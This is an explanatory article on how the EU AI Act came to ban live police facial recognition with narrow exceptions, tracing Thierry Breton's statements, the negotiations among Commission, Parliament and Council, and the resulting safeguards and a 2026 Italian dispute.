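# Thierry Breton on live facial recognition and police exceptions in the EU AI Act

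## The dispute over live facial recognition in the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of uses, sets requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" systems, and leaves most other AI alone. Its negotiators disagreed most about live facial recognition by the police, in which cameras scan everyone who passes and software looks for particular faces. The European Parliament voted to ban it, while member states' governments wanted their police to have some room to use it. Thierry Breton, the European Commissioner responsible for the law, defended a ban with a few exceptions.

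Breton, who is French, was Commissioner for the Internal Market from 2019 to September 2024 and became the public face of the Act. The European Commission proposes EU laws, but the directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of member state governments, adopt them. Each amends the proposal, and the two then have to agree on one text, usually in closed negotiations with the Commission called trilogues. Breton could therefore propose a rule, help broker it and argue for it in public, but he had no vote on it.

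### How live facial recognition works

The legal term is remote biometric identification, or RBI. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* define it as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their bodily traits with those in a reference database. RBI mainly uses faces, but it can also use gait or voice. Facial recognition software measures features such as the distance between the eyes or the length of the nose, turns them into a mathematical description of the face called a template, and looks for a stored template that is close enough.

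The AI Act does not bind police in Britain, which is outside the EU, but they use live facial recognition openly, so its steps are easy to follow there. According to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, officers mount a camera on a van or lamp-post and put up signs. The system checks each passing face against a watchlist of people whom the police or the courts want to find. If it finds a possible match, it sends an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures before deciding what to do. For everybody else, the software blurs the face and deletes the biometric data immediately. In *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, Jessup described an operation in Walthamstow, north-east London, where officers had compiled a watchlist of 16,000 names at about five that morning and were going to delete it at the end of the day.

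An alert does not always lead to an arrest. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a deployment in central London where the first alert came within an hour. Officers stopped a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions and that there was no arrest warrant.

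Unlocking a phone with one's face uses much the same mathematics as live facial recognition, but for a different purpose. The owner chooses to look at the phone, and the software checks that one face against a template stored on the device. Passport gates at airports work the same way. The Commission calls this verification and leaves it outside the ban because it affects only people who knowingly step up to the sensor. A live system in a station compares every traveller with thousands of strangers, and a sign announcing the cameras does not make the travellers' participation voluntary.

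Retrospective RBI, which the Act calls "post" RBI, differs from the live kind in its timing. In the Commission's example, a system that screens all visitors as they enter a concert is real-time RBI. If cameras only film the visitors, and the police later run the software on the footage to find out who committed an assault, the RBI is retrospective. The same equipment can often do both, so the Commission distinguishes them by whether there is a significant delay, which there is at least once the person has probably left the place. Some cases are harder to classify. An officer who covertly photographs someone with a phone and searches a database on the spot may, depending on the circumstances, be using real-time RBI.

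### From a possible moratorium to a ban with exceptions

The Commission's first recorded idea was stricter than anything it later proposed. In January 2020 the news site Euractiv obtained a draft White Paper, a policy document that the Commission issues before it legislates. Stolton's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* reported that the draft raised the possibility of banning facial recognition in public spaces for three to five years, for companies as well as public authorities, while experts worked out how to assess the technology's effects. Such a ban could have disrupted Germany's plan to install automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports.

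A moratorium on facial recognition was never settled Commission policy. The December draft of the White Paper listed five regulatory options, and the one on facial recognition was not among the three its drafters thought most likely. Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* noted that the drafters already doubted whether a ban was the best choice. The version of 21 January had dropped the idea. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* recorded that when the Commission published the White Paper on 19 February, its vice-president Margrethe Vestager instead promised a "broad European debate" on which circumstances, "if any", might justify the technology. None of these reports attributes the change to Breton.

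On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban the police from using real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find people suspected of any of the 32 kinds of offence covered by the European Arrest Warrant, under which one member state hands a suspect over to another. A court or an independent administrative authority would have to approve each use beforehand, except in urgent cases.

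The EU's own privacy watchdogs thought this far too weak. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU institutions. On 21 June 2021, in *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI*, they asked for a general ban on automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces, by anyone and "in any context". Their heads wrote that remote identification there "means the end of anonymity in those places". They objected to the practice itself, so narrowing the exceptions would not have satisfied them. Their opinion did not bind the legislators, but it gave the campaign for a full ban official backing.

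The governments, by contrast, wanted broader exceptions. France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022 and proposed that a threat would no longer have to be imminent, according to Statewatch's *EU AI Act plans to loosen controls*. It also proposed allowing police to use the technology to protect physical infrastructure and to look for suspects in any offence that carried a sentence of at least five years. Much of this remained in the position the Council adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, the ministers also wanted officers to be able to use the technology on a person who refused to give their name at an identity check or could not prove it. They also excluded prisons and border control areas from the definition of public space, so the ban would not apply there.

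### The Parliament's vote

The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament, wanted to keep the Commission's exceptions for live use, but it lost the committee vote on 11 May 2023. In return for supporting the rest of the text, it had obtained permission for police to use retrospective remote biometric identification (RBI) with a court's authorisation. It nonetheless surprised the other groups in June by tabling amendments to restore the exceptions for live use.

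Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reported that in the debate of 13 June, Geoffroy Didier, a French member of the EPP, accused the other groups of refusing to use AI "to protect children, catch criminals and protect us from terrorism". The argument is about time, since police looking for a kidnapped child, or for an attacker on the way to a target, may have an hour. A live alert gives them the person's current location, which a search through yesterday's recordings cannot do. That is a good reason for an exception in emergencies, but a much weaker one for using live cameras to look for suspects in crimes already committed, where an hour's delay seldom leads to a death.

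The opponents' best argument is that a camera cannot look for one face without scanning every face in view. Deleting the data of people who do not match limits what the police keep, but those people have still had their identity checked without being suspected of anything. The Commission concedes much of this, accepting in its guidelines that live remote biometric identification can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining a demonstration.

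The Commission also accepts that errors can fall unevenly by age, ethnicity, sex or disability, and that live use leaves little opportunity to correct them before officers act. Small error rates add up in a crowd. A system that wrongly flags one passer-by in ten thousand would produce ten false alerts a day at a station that 100,000 people cross daily. Officers would dismiss some of them after comparing the two pictures, but not necessarily all. In London, a community worker whom police had wrongly identified went to court with civil liberties campaigners and lost in April 2026, The Star reported. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, added in the Parliament's debate that the technology would also miss its targets. He warned that "those who want to hide will succeed" and that innocent people would suffer the consequences.

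The next day the Parliament rejected the EPP's amendments and adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The vote was on the whole law. Brando Benifei, the Italian Social Democrat who steered the text with the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, said afterwards that a very large majority of the EPP had supported it, so many of the votes in favour came from a group that had just tried to restore the exceptions. Even Benifei and Tudorache did not always distinguish live from retrospective use. In Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, Tudorache defends the text as balanced because police could use biometric identification with a court's explicit permission, but this applied only to recorded footage, and the Parliament's text had no exception for live use.

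### What the governments asked for

The first trilogue took place that same evening. The negotiators dealt with the easier chapters first, in July and early October, and left policing for later. By the autumn Spain was chairing the Council. It suggested keeping the ban with narrower exceptions than the Commission's in a note of 17 October, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Searches for victims would be limited to those of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, the list of 32 offences would shrink to 16, and only a judge could authorise a use. In November, Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* relayed a Euractiv report that the Parliament was seriously considering limited live use in exchange for other bans, including one on building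 face databases with images scraped from the internet.

Several governments found the Spanish offer too restrictive. The fullest account of their demands is *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), an Investigate Europe investigation that the French outlet Disclose published as a partner. It draws on more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. According to the minutes, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a longer list of crimes in late November 2023. Greece demanded that prisons and border zones stay outside any ban.

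France's main demand went beyond the list. On 18 November 2022, its representative had told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence from the law "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted the exclusion to cover any authority acting for national security. This would exempt those authorities from both the ban and the conditions attached to its exceptions, such as a judge's approval. Eight other governments, including Italy, Sweden and Finland, later spoke in support.

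On 24 November 2023, the French government sent a letter about a related ban, on using biometric data to sort people by belief or origin. France thought it "very important" that police could still search for someone who displayed a religious belief or political opinion, for instance by wearing a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. *Directive européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle*, a question that the left-wing deputy Bernalicis put to the French government in January 2025, quoted the letter but left out the condition about extremism and terrorism.

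The investigation relies partly on anonymous sources, but the reply to Bernalicis confirms its main point. Jean-Noël Barrot, who was France's minister for digital affairs during the final talks and foreign minister by the time of the reply, agreed that France had asked for derogations. He argued that national security is a matter for the member states and not for the EU to regulate. Tréguer contrasts this with the government's earlier position at home. He recalls in *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition* that in late 2022, in a debate on video surveillance at the Paris Olympics, the sports minister told parliament that the government did not want a biometric identification system "either now or in the future". Tréguer campaigns against the technology, but the contrast he draws is based on a public statement.

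The text that the Council proposed in the last trilogue also leaked, and Henning published it in full in *The Member States' Wish List*. Its list of crimes had grown from 16 in October to 19. The new list dropped racism and xenophobia and added computer crime, environmental crime, trafficking in cultural goods and the seizure of aircraft or ships. This passage already reflected talks with the Parliament, so it does not show only what the governments wanted. They had conceded less on recorded footage. The Parliament insisted on involving a judge, but the Council offered only to have police notify the authorities that they were using such a system.

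### The last trilogue

The final round began on Wednesday 6 December 2023. Spain was in a hurry because European elections were due the following June and Hungary would take over the chair of the Council soon after. The first session lasted about 22 hours, much of it spent on the rules for large general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. An official in the room told Maggiore and colleagues that the exhausted negotiators did not reach the prohibitions until six in the morning. Some dozed off in the hall while others argued about live face scanning, according to Bloomberg News' *EU strikes deal to regulate ChatGPT, AI tech in landmark act* (2023), and on Thursday the talks broke off without agreement on the issue.

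The Parliament's side was also divided. Henning, drawing on Euractiv's reporting, writes that Tudorache supported the Council's demands for at least part of the talks. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish leader of the Social Democrats, whose party governed in Madrid and wanted a success for its presidency. Benifei kept opposing the demands, and the Parliament's negotiators eventually settled on a common list of counter-demands.

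Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council met again on Friday, 8 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that they were moving between separate rooms that day, still looking for safeguards on police use of remote biometric identification that both sides could accept. They reached a deal late that night, after more than 37 hours of talks over the week.

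## What Breton said about facial recognition and policing

Breton's fullest defence of the new rules on live facial recognition takes up only a few sentences of the statement he published on the night of the deal. He had spoken about AI many times since joining the Commission in 2019, but mostly about data, industry and the large technology companies. Readers have to infer his position on police cameras from a handful of dated remarks, read alongside the proposal he was defending.

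### Early remarks on AI

On 10 February 2020, nine days before the Commission published its White Paper, the Parliament debated automated decisions and consumer protection. Breton spoke twice, according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2020), and mentioned neither facial recognition nor the police. This was largely because of the debate's subject, as members had asked him about defective products, biased data and the transparency of algorithms. Tomislav Sokol, a Croatian EPP member, mentioned face recognition as one of the benefits people already enjoyed from AI, but Breton did not respond to this.

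On AI in general, Breton warned against regulating its uses too much, because it was too early and the technology would soon move on. He preferred to look at the data that went into a system. According to Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton give a taste of their plans before the European Parliament*, he had told the Parliament's Industry Committee to focus on "the nature of the data that feeds an algorithm". He also insisted that AI products respect European values and leave people free to choose, so that nobody became the prisoner of an algorithm.

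Live facial recognition fits badly into this scheme. Better data can make a system more accurate, but passers-by still cannot choose whether it checks them. In the debate, Breton did not discuss that problem or the moratorium that the Commission had dropped a few weeks earlier.

Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes new rules on artificial intelligence* reported that Breton and Vestager presented the AI Act to the public on 21 April 2021. The whole Commission proposed the ban on police use of live facial recognition and its three exceptions, so Breton had agreed to defend them but might have written something different alone.

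### "When it is used systematically"

On 18 June 2023, four days after the Parliament voted to remove the exceptions for live use, Breton made his clearest remark on the subject before the final talks. In *Artificial intelligence*, a statement that drew on an interview with the newspaper Le Parisien, Breton (2023) named two uses of AI that Europe should ban. One was social scoring, in which the authorities collect data on citizens without their knowledge and rate them. The other was "real-time facial recognition when it is used systematically".

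He did not define "systematic" use. Taken literally, a ban on systematic use would still let police use live facial recognition occasionally, whereas the Parliament's text would have prohibited using it even for an hour to look for one kidnapped child. Breton's wording is much closer to the Commission's 2021 design, which barred police from running a live system routinely but let them switch it on for a particular search.

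The word "systematic" only approximately matches the 2021 proposal, which sorted uses by purpose and not by frequency. Police who used live facial recognition on a single afternoon to catch pickpockets would have broken the ban, though nobody would call that systematic. Most people would call it systematic if a force obtained approval every week to look for a different murder suspect, yet that would have been legal. The software also checks every face in view whether it runs for an hour or a year, so in one sense any use of it is systematic. Breton cannot have meant that sense, because a ban on all use would have left no room for the exceptions in his own proposal.

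One adverb is weak evidence here, because Le Parisien is a French newspaper and in French *systématiquement* often means little more than "as a matter of course". Breton also sometimes summarised the Act loosely. At a hearing in Paris in April 2024, he told French deputies that its ban extended to AI in recruitment and health, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* (2024). The Act in fact allows AI in both fields under conditions, and in the June 2023 statement Breton himself had described medical software as something to certify before use.

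The words around the adverb are better evidence. Breton wrote "we are proposing" even though the Parliament now wanted a stricter rule, so he was still describing the Commission's text. He told readers that the governments had agreed to the proposal "with a few amendments" and that the Parliament had adopted its position, but not that the two disagreed about facial recognition. He argued that Europe had to be able to use AI "with appropriate safeguards" where it offered solutions, but his example was software that helps interpret X-rays, and he made no case for police use.

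### The statement of 8 December 2023

Breton (2023) made that case briefly in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, after the negotiations had ended. He dropped the word "systematically" and listed real-time facial recognition among the agreed bans, "with a small number of well-defined exemptions and safeguards". He wrote that the negotiators had spent a long time balancing AI's potential to support law enforcement against citizens' fundamental rights, and that "we do not want any mass surveillance in Europe". He also gave his general maxim, to regulate "as little as possible, as much as needed".

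Breton said that Europe should have no mass surveillance, that AI can help the police, and that live facial recognition is banned as a rule, with a few well-defined exceptions that carry safeguards. The maxim connects these claims because one half of it is a reason to restrict police use of the technology and the other half is a reason to allow some.

Breton wanted as little regulation as possible, and his rejection of mass surveillance explains why he wanted any. He did not say what he counted as mass surveillance. He was consistent if he meant watching a population continuously, but if the term also covers scanning a whole crowd to find one person, the exceptions permit some of what he said Europe did not want. His use of "systematically" in June suggests he meant continuous monitoring, though he never connected the two remarks.

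Breton stopped short of a total ban because, he claimed, AI can help the police. If live facial recognition were useless to them, they would lose nothing from a total ban, which would also be simpler to enforce. Breton gave no example or figure to show how useful it was, whereas the EPP's speakers had at least cited missing children and terrorists.

Breton justified banning live facial recognition, rather than regulating it more lightly, with what he called a risk-based approach. Under this approach, the EU bans uses that violate fundamental rights, sets rules for high-risk uses and leaves low-risk uses alone. He placed live facial recognition among the banned uses and "certain uses of AI in law enforcement" among the high-risk ones. Because live facial recognition is banned by default, the police have to show that a planned use falls within an exception.

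For the ban to work, the exceptions have to be few and well defined. A long list would let routine scanning back in, and vague wording would let police decide for themselves when the ban applied. Safeguards address the risk that remains in the permitted cases, and they restrict police less than a ban would. This reasoning is consistent, but Breton's statement named none of the exceptions or safeguards. Judging whether the exceptions were few and well defined, and whether the safeguards were protective, requires reading the legal text.

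The maxim also does not lead to his conclusion by itself. The members of the Parliament who voted for a full ban could have accepted it word for word, since they thought a full ban was needed. So could the governments that wanted a longer list of crimes. They disagreed about how much regulation was necessary. Breton asserted that the negotiators had found the right balance but did not explain why it was right.

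The maxim also works differently for police than for business. Leaving a start-up unregulated gives it more freedom, but leaving police cameras unregulated gives the police more freedom and passers-by less. European human rights law normally expects the state to justify each interference with private life. Breton's position partly follows that principle, since it begins with a ban and makes police use the exception. But he took that position because he judged the technology dangerous, and a preference for light regulation would not have led him to it.

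### After the deal

On 12 March 2024, the day before the Parliament's final vote, Breton opened the debate for the Commission. According to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024), he repeated a sentence from December almost word for word, saying that the risk-based approach allowed the EU to ban uses of AI that violated fundamental rights. This time he gave no example of a banned use, and his opening speech did not mention biometrics. He gave health as his example of a high-risk use.

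Other speakers raised the subject and disagreed about the text they were about to adopt. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, regretted that the Parliament had failed to win a ban on real-time biometric surveillance over the member states' opposition, although it had secured important legal hurdles. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, was proud of the "clear limits" on facial recognition in public space but would have liked to close every loophole. Jean-Lin Lacapelle, from the far-right Identity and Democracy group, was glad that police could use AI to look for abduction victims and investigate planned attacks. Breton called the text a historic and balanced compromise.

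Three weeks later, Breton signed a more direct statement about the police. It was a letter of 3 April, co-signed by Maroš Šefčovič, an executive vice-president, in which the European Commission (2024) replied to the French National Assembly's opinion on the AI Act. The Commission recognised that public security justifies police use of AI in a controlled environment, subject to conditions and safeguards and with respect for fundamental rights, privacy and data protection. It added that the December agreement contained all these elements.

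The letter begins by justifying police use and then attaches conditions, whereas Breton's December statement began with a ban and then allowed exceptions. This difference is weak evidence of a move towards the governments' side, because the letter concerns police use of AI in general, most of which the Act never banned, and does not mention facial recognition or any other biometric technique. The letter was also a courteous reply to a national parliament, in which the Commission stressed the points on which the two agreed.

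Breton appeared before the Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 30 April 2024, at the hearing where he misdescribed the rules on recruitment and health. He spoke for more than two hours, mostly about defence, industry and digital markets. The transcript contains nothing on facial recognition. He again used social scoring as his example of what the Act prohibits.

He resigned from the Commission that September. On 15 April 2026 he returned to the Assembly to give evidence under oath to an inquiry into France's dependence on foreign technology. Its chairman, Philippe Latombe, asked about the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the AI Act. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* (2026), Breton replied that he had never seen laws challenged so soon after three or four years of parliamentary work, before anyone could measure their effects. He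 asked how anyone could want to simplify or even unpick them. If new problems arose, he preferred to keep the framework and add laws to it.

He did not discuss police use of biometric identification at that hearing either. He came closest when he complained that American companies wanted to bring their own payment and recognition systems to Europe, and responded that identity cards belong to the state. That argument is about who should control identification, not when police may scan a crowd. His defence of the AI Act does not reveal his view on that question either, because keeping the Act as it stands means keeping both the ban and its exceptions.

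### His own view and the Commission's line

Breton's public remarks from 2021 to 2024 were all consistent with the Commission's original design. He held to it in June 2023, when the Parliament had just voted for something stricter, and he described the final deal in the same terms. His emphasis shifted, however, from the danger of systematic use in June to the balance between policing and rights in December. He expressed no view on facial recognition in his February 2020 speeches, so they don't show whether he changed his mind before the proposal.

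A commissioner would also be expected to be consistent in public, whatever he thought privately, because commissioners adopt proposals jointly and then defend them. In 2026, Breton played down his reputation as the "architect" of the EU's digital laws. He said he had provided the impetus and worked with his teams, but the full college of commissioners had approved the texts after many discussions, and the Parliament and the Council had then amended them extensively.

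Breton's pronouns give a small clue to which ideas he considered his own. In December 2023 he wrote "my approach" about the maxim and "I promoted" about the risk-based method, but he used "we" when he rejected mass surveillance and when he described the ban and its exceptions. He had also used "we" in June when he spoke of proposing a ban. He therefore claimed the maxim most clearly as his own. He probably supported the ban as well, since he gave live facial recognition as an example of a ban in both statements. But these remarks do not show which exceptions he would have chosen himself, or whether he could have accepted the Parliament's version.

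France was among the governments pressing hardest for police powers, but Breton's nationality is not good evidence of his own position either. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the 2026 hearing, he recalled the oath that commissioners take in Luxembourg to forget their country of origin while in office and serve only the general European interest. The oath does not prove how he behaved in negotiations, but none of his statements repeats the French demands. By the time of the hearing, he had been out of office for a year and a half and could have given his own views, but the deputies asked him about online platforms, computer chips and lobbying.

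## What the agreed exceptions allow police to do

The December 2023 deal became Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (h) of its first paragraph contains the ban on live facial recognition and its exceptions, and paragraphs 2 to 7 contain most of the safeguards. Police can rely on the exceptions only if their member state has passed its own law allowing this, and without one the ban is total.

### When the ban applies

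The ban covers using a system, but not developing or selling one. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, takes four conditions for the ban from the Commission's guidelines: the system must perform remote biometric identification (RBI), it must work in real time, the place must be open to the public, and the purpose must be law enforcement. If any condition is not met, the ban does not apply, though other rules may still apply.

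Police cannot turn a live system into a retrospective one by adding a short delay. A publicly accessible space is any physical space, publicly or privately owned, that an undetermined number of people can enter, even if they need a ticket. Stadiums and shopping centres therefore count, along with streets and stations. Offices that only employees may enter do not count. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, also exclude prisons and border control, as Greece had demanded in November 2023.

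Law enforcement means preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, carrying out sentences, and guarding against threats to public security. The ban applies to the police and anyone acting on their behalf, such as a station operator that scans travellers at the request of the police.

### Victims, threats and suspects

Police may use live RBI only where it is "strictly necessary" for one of the purposes in the Act. These include searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons. A missing person can be of any age and need not be a crime victim, so a man with dementia who has walked out of a care home would qualify. FPF notes that where national law treats such searches as an administrative matter rather than a criminal one, as some countries do, the ban does not apply to them and they are governed by the General Data Protection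 Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Police may also use live RBI to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to someone's life or physical safety. The standard is lower for a terrorist attack, because the threat must be genuine but may be either present or "foreseeable". An attack planned for next month can be foreseeable without being imminent. This exception has the vaguest boundary of those Breton called well defined.

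Finally, police may locate or identify someone suspected of a serious crime, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence. The crime has to pass two tests. It must appear in Annex II of the Act, and the law of the country concerned must punish it with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Annex II has 16 entries:

- terrorism, sabotage, the seizure of aircraft or ships, and trafficking in nuclear material;
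- murder or grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping, and crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court;
- trafficking in people, drugs, weapons or human organs, and the sexual exploitation of children;
- organised or armed robbery, environmental crime, and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the other offences.

The four years refer to the longest sentence the law allows, not the one a suspect is likely to get. Each country defines its own crimes and sets its own penalties, so the same act may justify a live search in one country but not in another. The suspect also need not be dangerous at the time of the search, so police may look for someone over a robbery committed a year ago.

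### The safeguards in order

The enabling law must specify which exceptions the country adopts, for which of the 16 offences, and who authorises each use. The government must notify the Commission of these rules within 30 days of adopting them. The government may make the rules stricter than the Act, or adopt none.

Police may then use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual, which rules out a watchlist of everybody with a criminal record. FPF reads the guidelines as relaxing the targeting requirement for terrorist threats, presumably because police may know of a plot before they know who is in it. Police also have to weigh the harm they expect if they do not use the system against its effects on the rights of everyone it would scan, and limit the time, area and people concerned.

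Before first using live facial recognition, the police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. It describes the purpose, how long and how often they will run the system, which groups it will affect, how it could harm them, and how officers will supervise it. The police must also register the system in a non-public section of an EU database, though in an urgent case they may register it later.

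Before each use, the police must get authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. They submit a reasoned request, which the court or authority may grant only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate. The police need this authorisation for each search in addition to the impact assessment, which covers the system and its risks in general.

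In an emergency, officers may start a search before asking for authorisation, but they must ask within 24 hours. The guidelines allow this only where it was "effectively and objectively impossible" to ask beforehand. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete all the data, results and outputs. The Act sets no deadline for the authority's answer, so national law has to prevent an unauthorised search from continuing while a judge considers the request.

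An alert alone cannot justify an arrest or any other decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. Two competent people normally have to check the match separately before anyone acts on it, but a country may exempt its police if its law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

Each time police use live facial recognition, they must notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems in that country. Both authorities send annual reports to the Commission, which publishes combined figures showing how often courts approved and refused requests, but leaves out sensitive operational details.

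### What changed from the 2021 proposal

The Commission's proposal already required a national law before police could use an exception. The negotiators shortened the list of offences and added most of the procedure for using an exception.

| | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Potential victims of any crime, including missing children | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons of any age |
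| Threats | Specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or of a terrorist attack | Same standard for life and safety; a genuine and foreseeable threat is enough for terrorism |
| Suspects | 32 offences, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | 16 offences, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Urgent cases | Authorisation during or after use, with no deadline | Request within 24 hours, and deletion after a refusal |
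| Impact assessment by police | Not required | Required before use |
| Notification and annual reports on use | Not required | Required |

Halving the list of offences restricts the police less than it seems to. The list no longer includes fraud, corruption, forgery and trafficking in stolen vehicles, but police seldom need to search a crowd for suspects in those crimes. It still includes murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, for which they are much more likely to want a live search. Computer crime and trafficking in cultural goods, which were in the Council's leaked text of December 2023, were also removed.

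The looser wording on terrorism gave the governments part of what France had sought in 2022, when it proposed that threats need no longer be imminent. The procedural changes tightened the limits on police and matter more in daily practice. The 2021 text set no deadline for an officer who started an urgent search to tell a judge, and its Article 5 did not require the police to delete anything if the judge then refused.

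### A robbery suspect at a railway station

Suppose a country has adopted all the exceptions and the whole list of offences. Its police want to arrest a named man for robbing a jeweller's shop at gunpoint, and an informant tells them that the man will leave the city by train on Friday evening. Armed robbery is in Annex II, and the country punishes it with up to ten years in prison. The police have already completed the impact assessment for their system and registered the system.

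On Wednesday the police send a judge a request with the evidence against the man, his photograph and the informant's tip. They ask to run two cameras at the main entrance from six until ten on Friday evening, with only his face on the watchlist. The judge has to consider whether plain-clothes officers with a copy of the photograph could find him without scanning anyone. The station is large, with many platforms, and the man has changed his appearance before, so the judge authorises the two cameras for those four hours.

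On Friday, 8,000 people walk through the entrance. At twenty past eight the software sends an alert. Two officers separately compare the pictures and think the match is good. Their colleagues stop the man and check his papers before arresting him. At ten the police switch the system off. They notify the two authorities, and the search later appears as one entry in the annual figures.

The police must still delete the data of the 7,999 other people. Article 5 requires deletion only when an authority refuses an urgent request, so this duty comes from ordinary data protection law, which forbids police from keeping personal data longer than they need it. If the tip had arrived at half past five on Friday, officers could have started at six without authorisation, as long as they applied for it by six on Saturday. If the authority had then refused, they would have had to delete everything, including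 the alert that led them to the man.

If the man had robbed the shop alone and unarmed, the live search would be unlawful, and neither a judge nor a national law could authorise it. Annex II covers only "organised or armed" robbery, so it would not include his crime, even though that crime may carry a sentence of more than four years. The police could still send officers to the station with his photograph, or run facial recognition on the recordings after the evening was over.

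### Outside the ban

That later search is retrospective RBI, which the Act classes as high-risk and allows. Article 26 requires police to get authorisation when they use it to search for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime. They must apply beforehand or within 48 hours. A court can grant the authorisation, as can an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. The Act requires that authority to be independent for live use but not for retrospective use. These rules are a compromise between the Parliament, which wanted a judge to give authorisation, and the Council, which offered only notification.

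Police need no authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. If a camera has filmed an unknown man committing an assault, for example, they may compare his face with their database. Once they know his name and want to trace him through a month of station recordings, the authorisation rule applies. The Act sets no list of offences or minimum sentence for these searches, so police may run them even for a stolen bicycle. But the Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. Police also cannot take a decision against someone based solely on a match.

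Live RBI for purposes other than law enforcement also falls outside the ban. A supermarket that scans customers on its own behalf to keep out known shoplifters has to follow the rules for high-risk systems and the GDPR, which prohibits processing biometric data to identify people unless one of a few grounds applies. Supermarkets may find it hard to meet any of these grounds. FPF cites a decision in which the Dutch data protection authority rejected a third party's interest in fighting crime as a legal basis for processing biometric data.

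The national security exclusion is broader because it applies to the whole Act, not just the ban. Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" carrying out the activity. This gave France what it had asked for in 2022. A police force working for national security gets the same exclusion as an intelligence service, although its national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights still bind it.

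The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so the Act applies if the force later uses the same cameras to look for a robber. Terrorism is harder to classify because it is both a crime listed in Annex II and a threat to national security. Two agencies could look for the same person in the same station, one to prepare a prosecution and the other to protect the state, and only the first would have to follow Article 5.

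### The Italian dispute of 2026

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines two days later. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. National legislators are therefore the first to turn its wording into police procedure, and Italy's law shows how much they have to decide.

On 24 June 2026 the Italian government sent parliament a draft decree that adopted all three exceptions (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). To prevent serious threats or find missing people and victims, the police would ask a public prosecutor, who could authorise live RBI for up to 15 days at a time. To look for a suspect in a criminal investigation, the prosecutor would in turn have to ask a judge. In urgent preventive cases the police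 could begin after telling the prosecutor, even orally, and would have 24 hours to apply. The prosecutor would then have another 24 hours to decide, a deadline the Act does not set.

Article 10 of the draft, on retrospective RBI, went further. At places or events with particular security needs, cameras could collect the biometric data of everyone who entered. The data could be stored for seven days, along with each person's name and, where seats were numbered, their seat. Police would run comparisons on the data only after a crime, and only to identify people already under suspicion.

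On 30 July the Commission's spokesperson told reporters that facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces was prohibited. Savonanews' *Riconoscimento facciale, Bruxelles* (2026) names the spokesperson as Thomas Regnier, and Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026) quotes him as calling this "a clear ban", meant to stop the authorities from monitoring people's daily movements. He added that he did not have all the details and was not prejudging the Italian case. The government replied that Italy would keep respecting EU law, and a committee of the lower house postponed its vote on the draft.

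Regnier's summary was broader than the law because it left out the exceptions and the difference between live and retrospective use. The plan to store spectators' faces probably was not real-time RBI, because the faces were not compared as spectators entered. It could still have been unlawful under data protection law, which lets police process biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary. Collecting every spectator's face in case one of them commits a crime is hard to justify under that standard.

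The cabinet approved the decree on 4 August with changes. According to *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026), cameras at squares, stadiums and marches may still record, but the system may not process anyone's biometric data in advance. Police can use facial recognition on the recordings only after a crime, to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect. The images are deleted after seven days. The decree is stricter than the Act, which lets police use retrospective RBI to identify unknown suspects.

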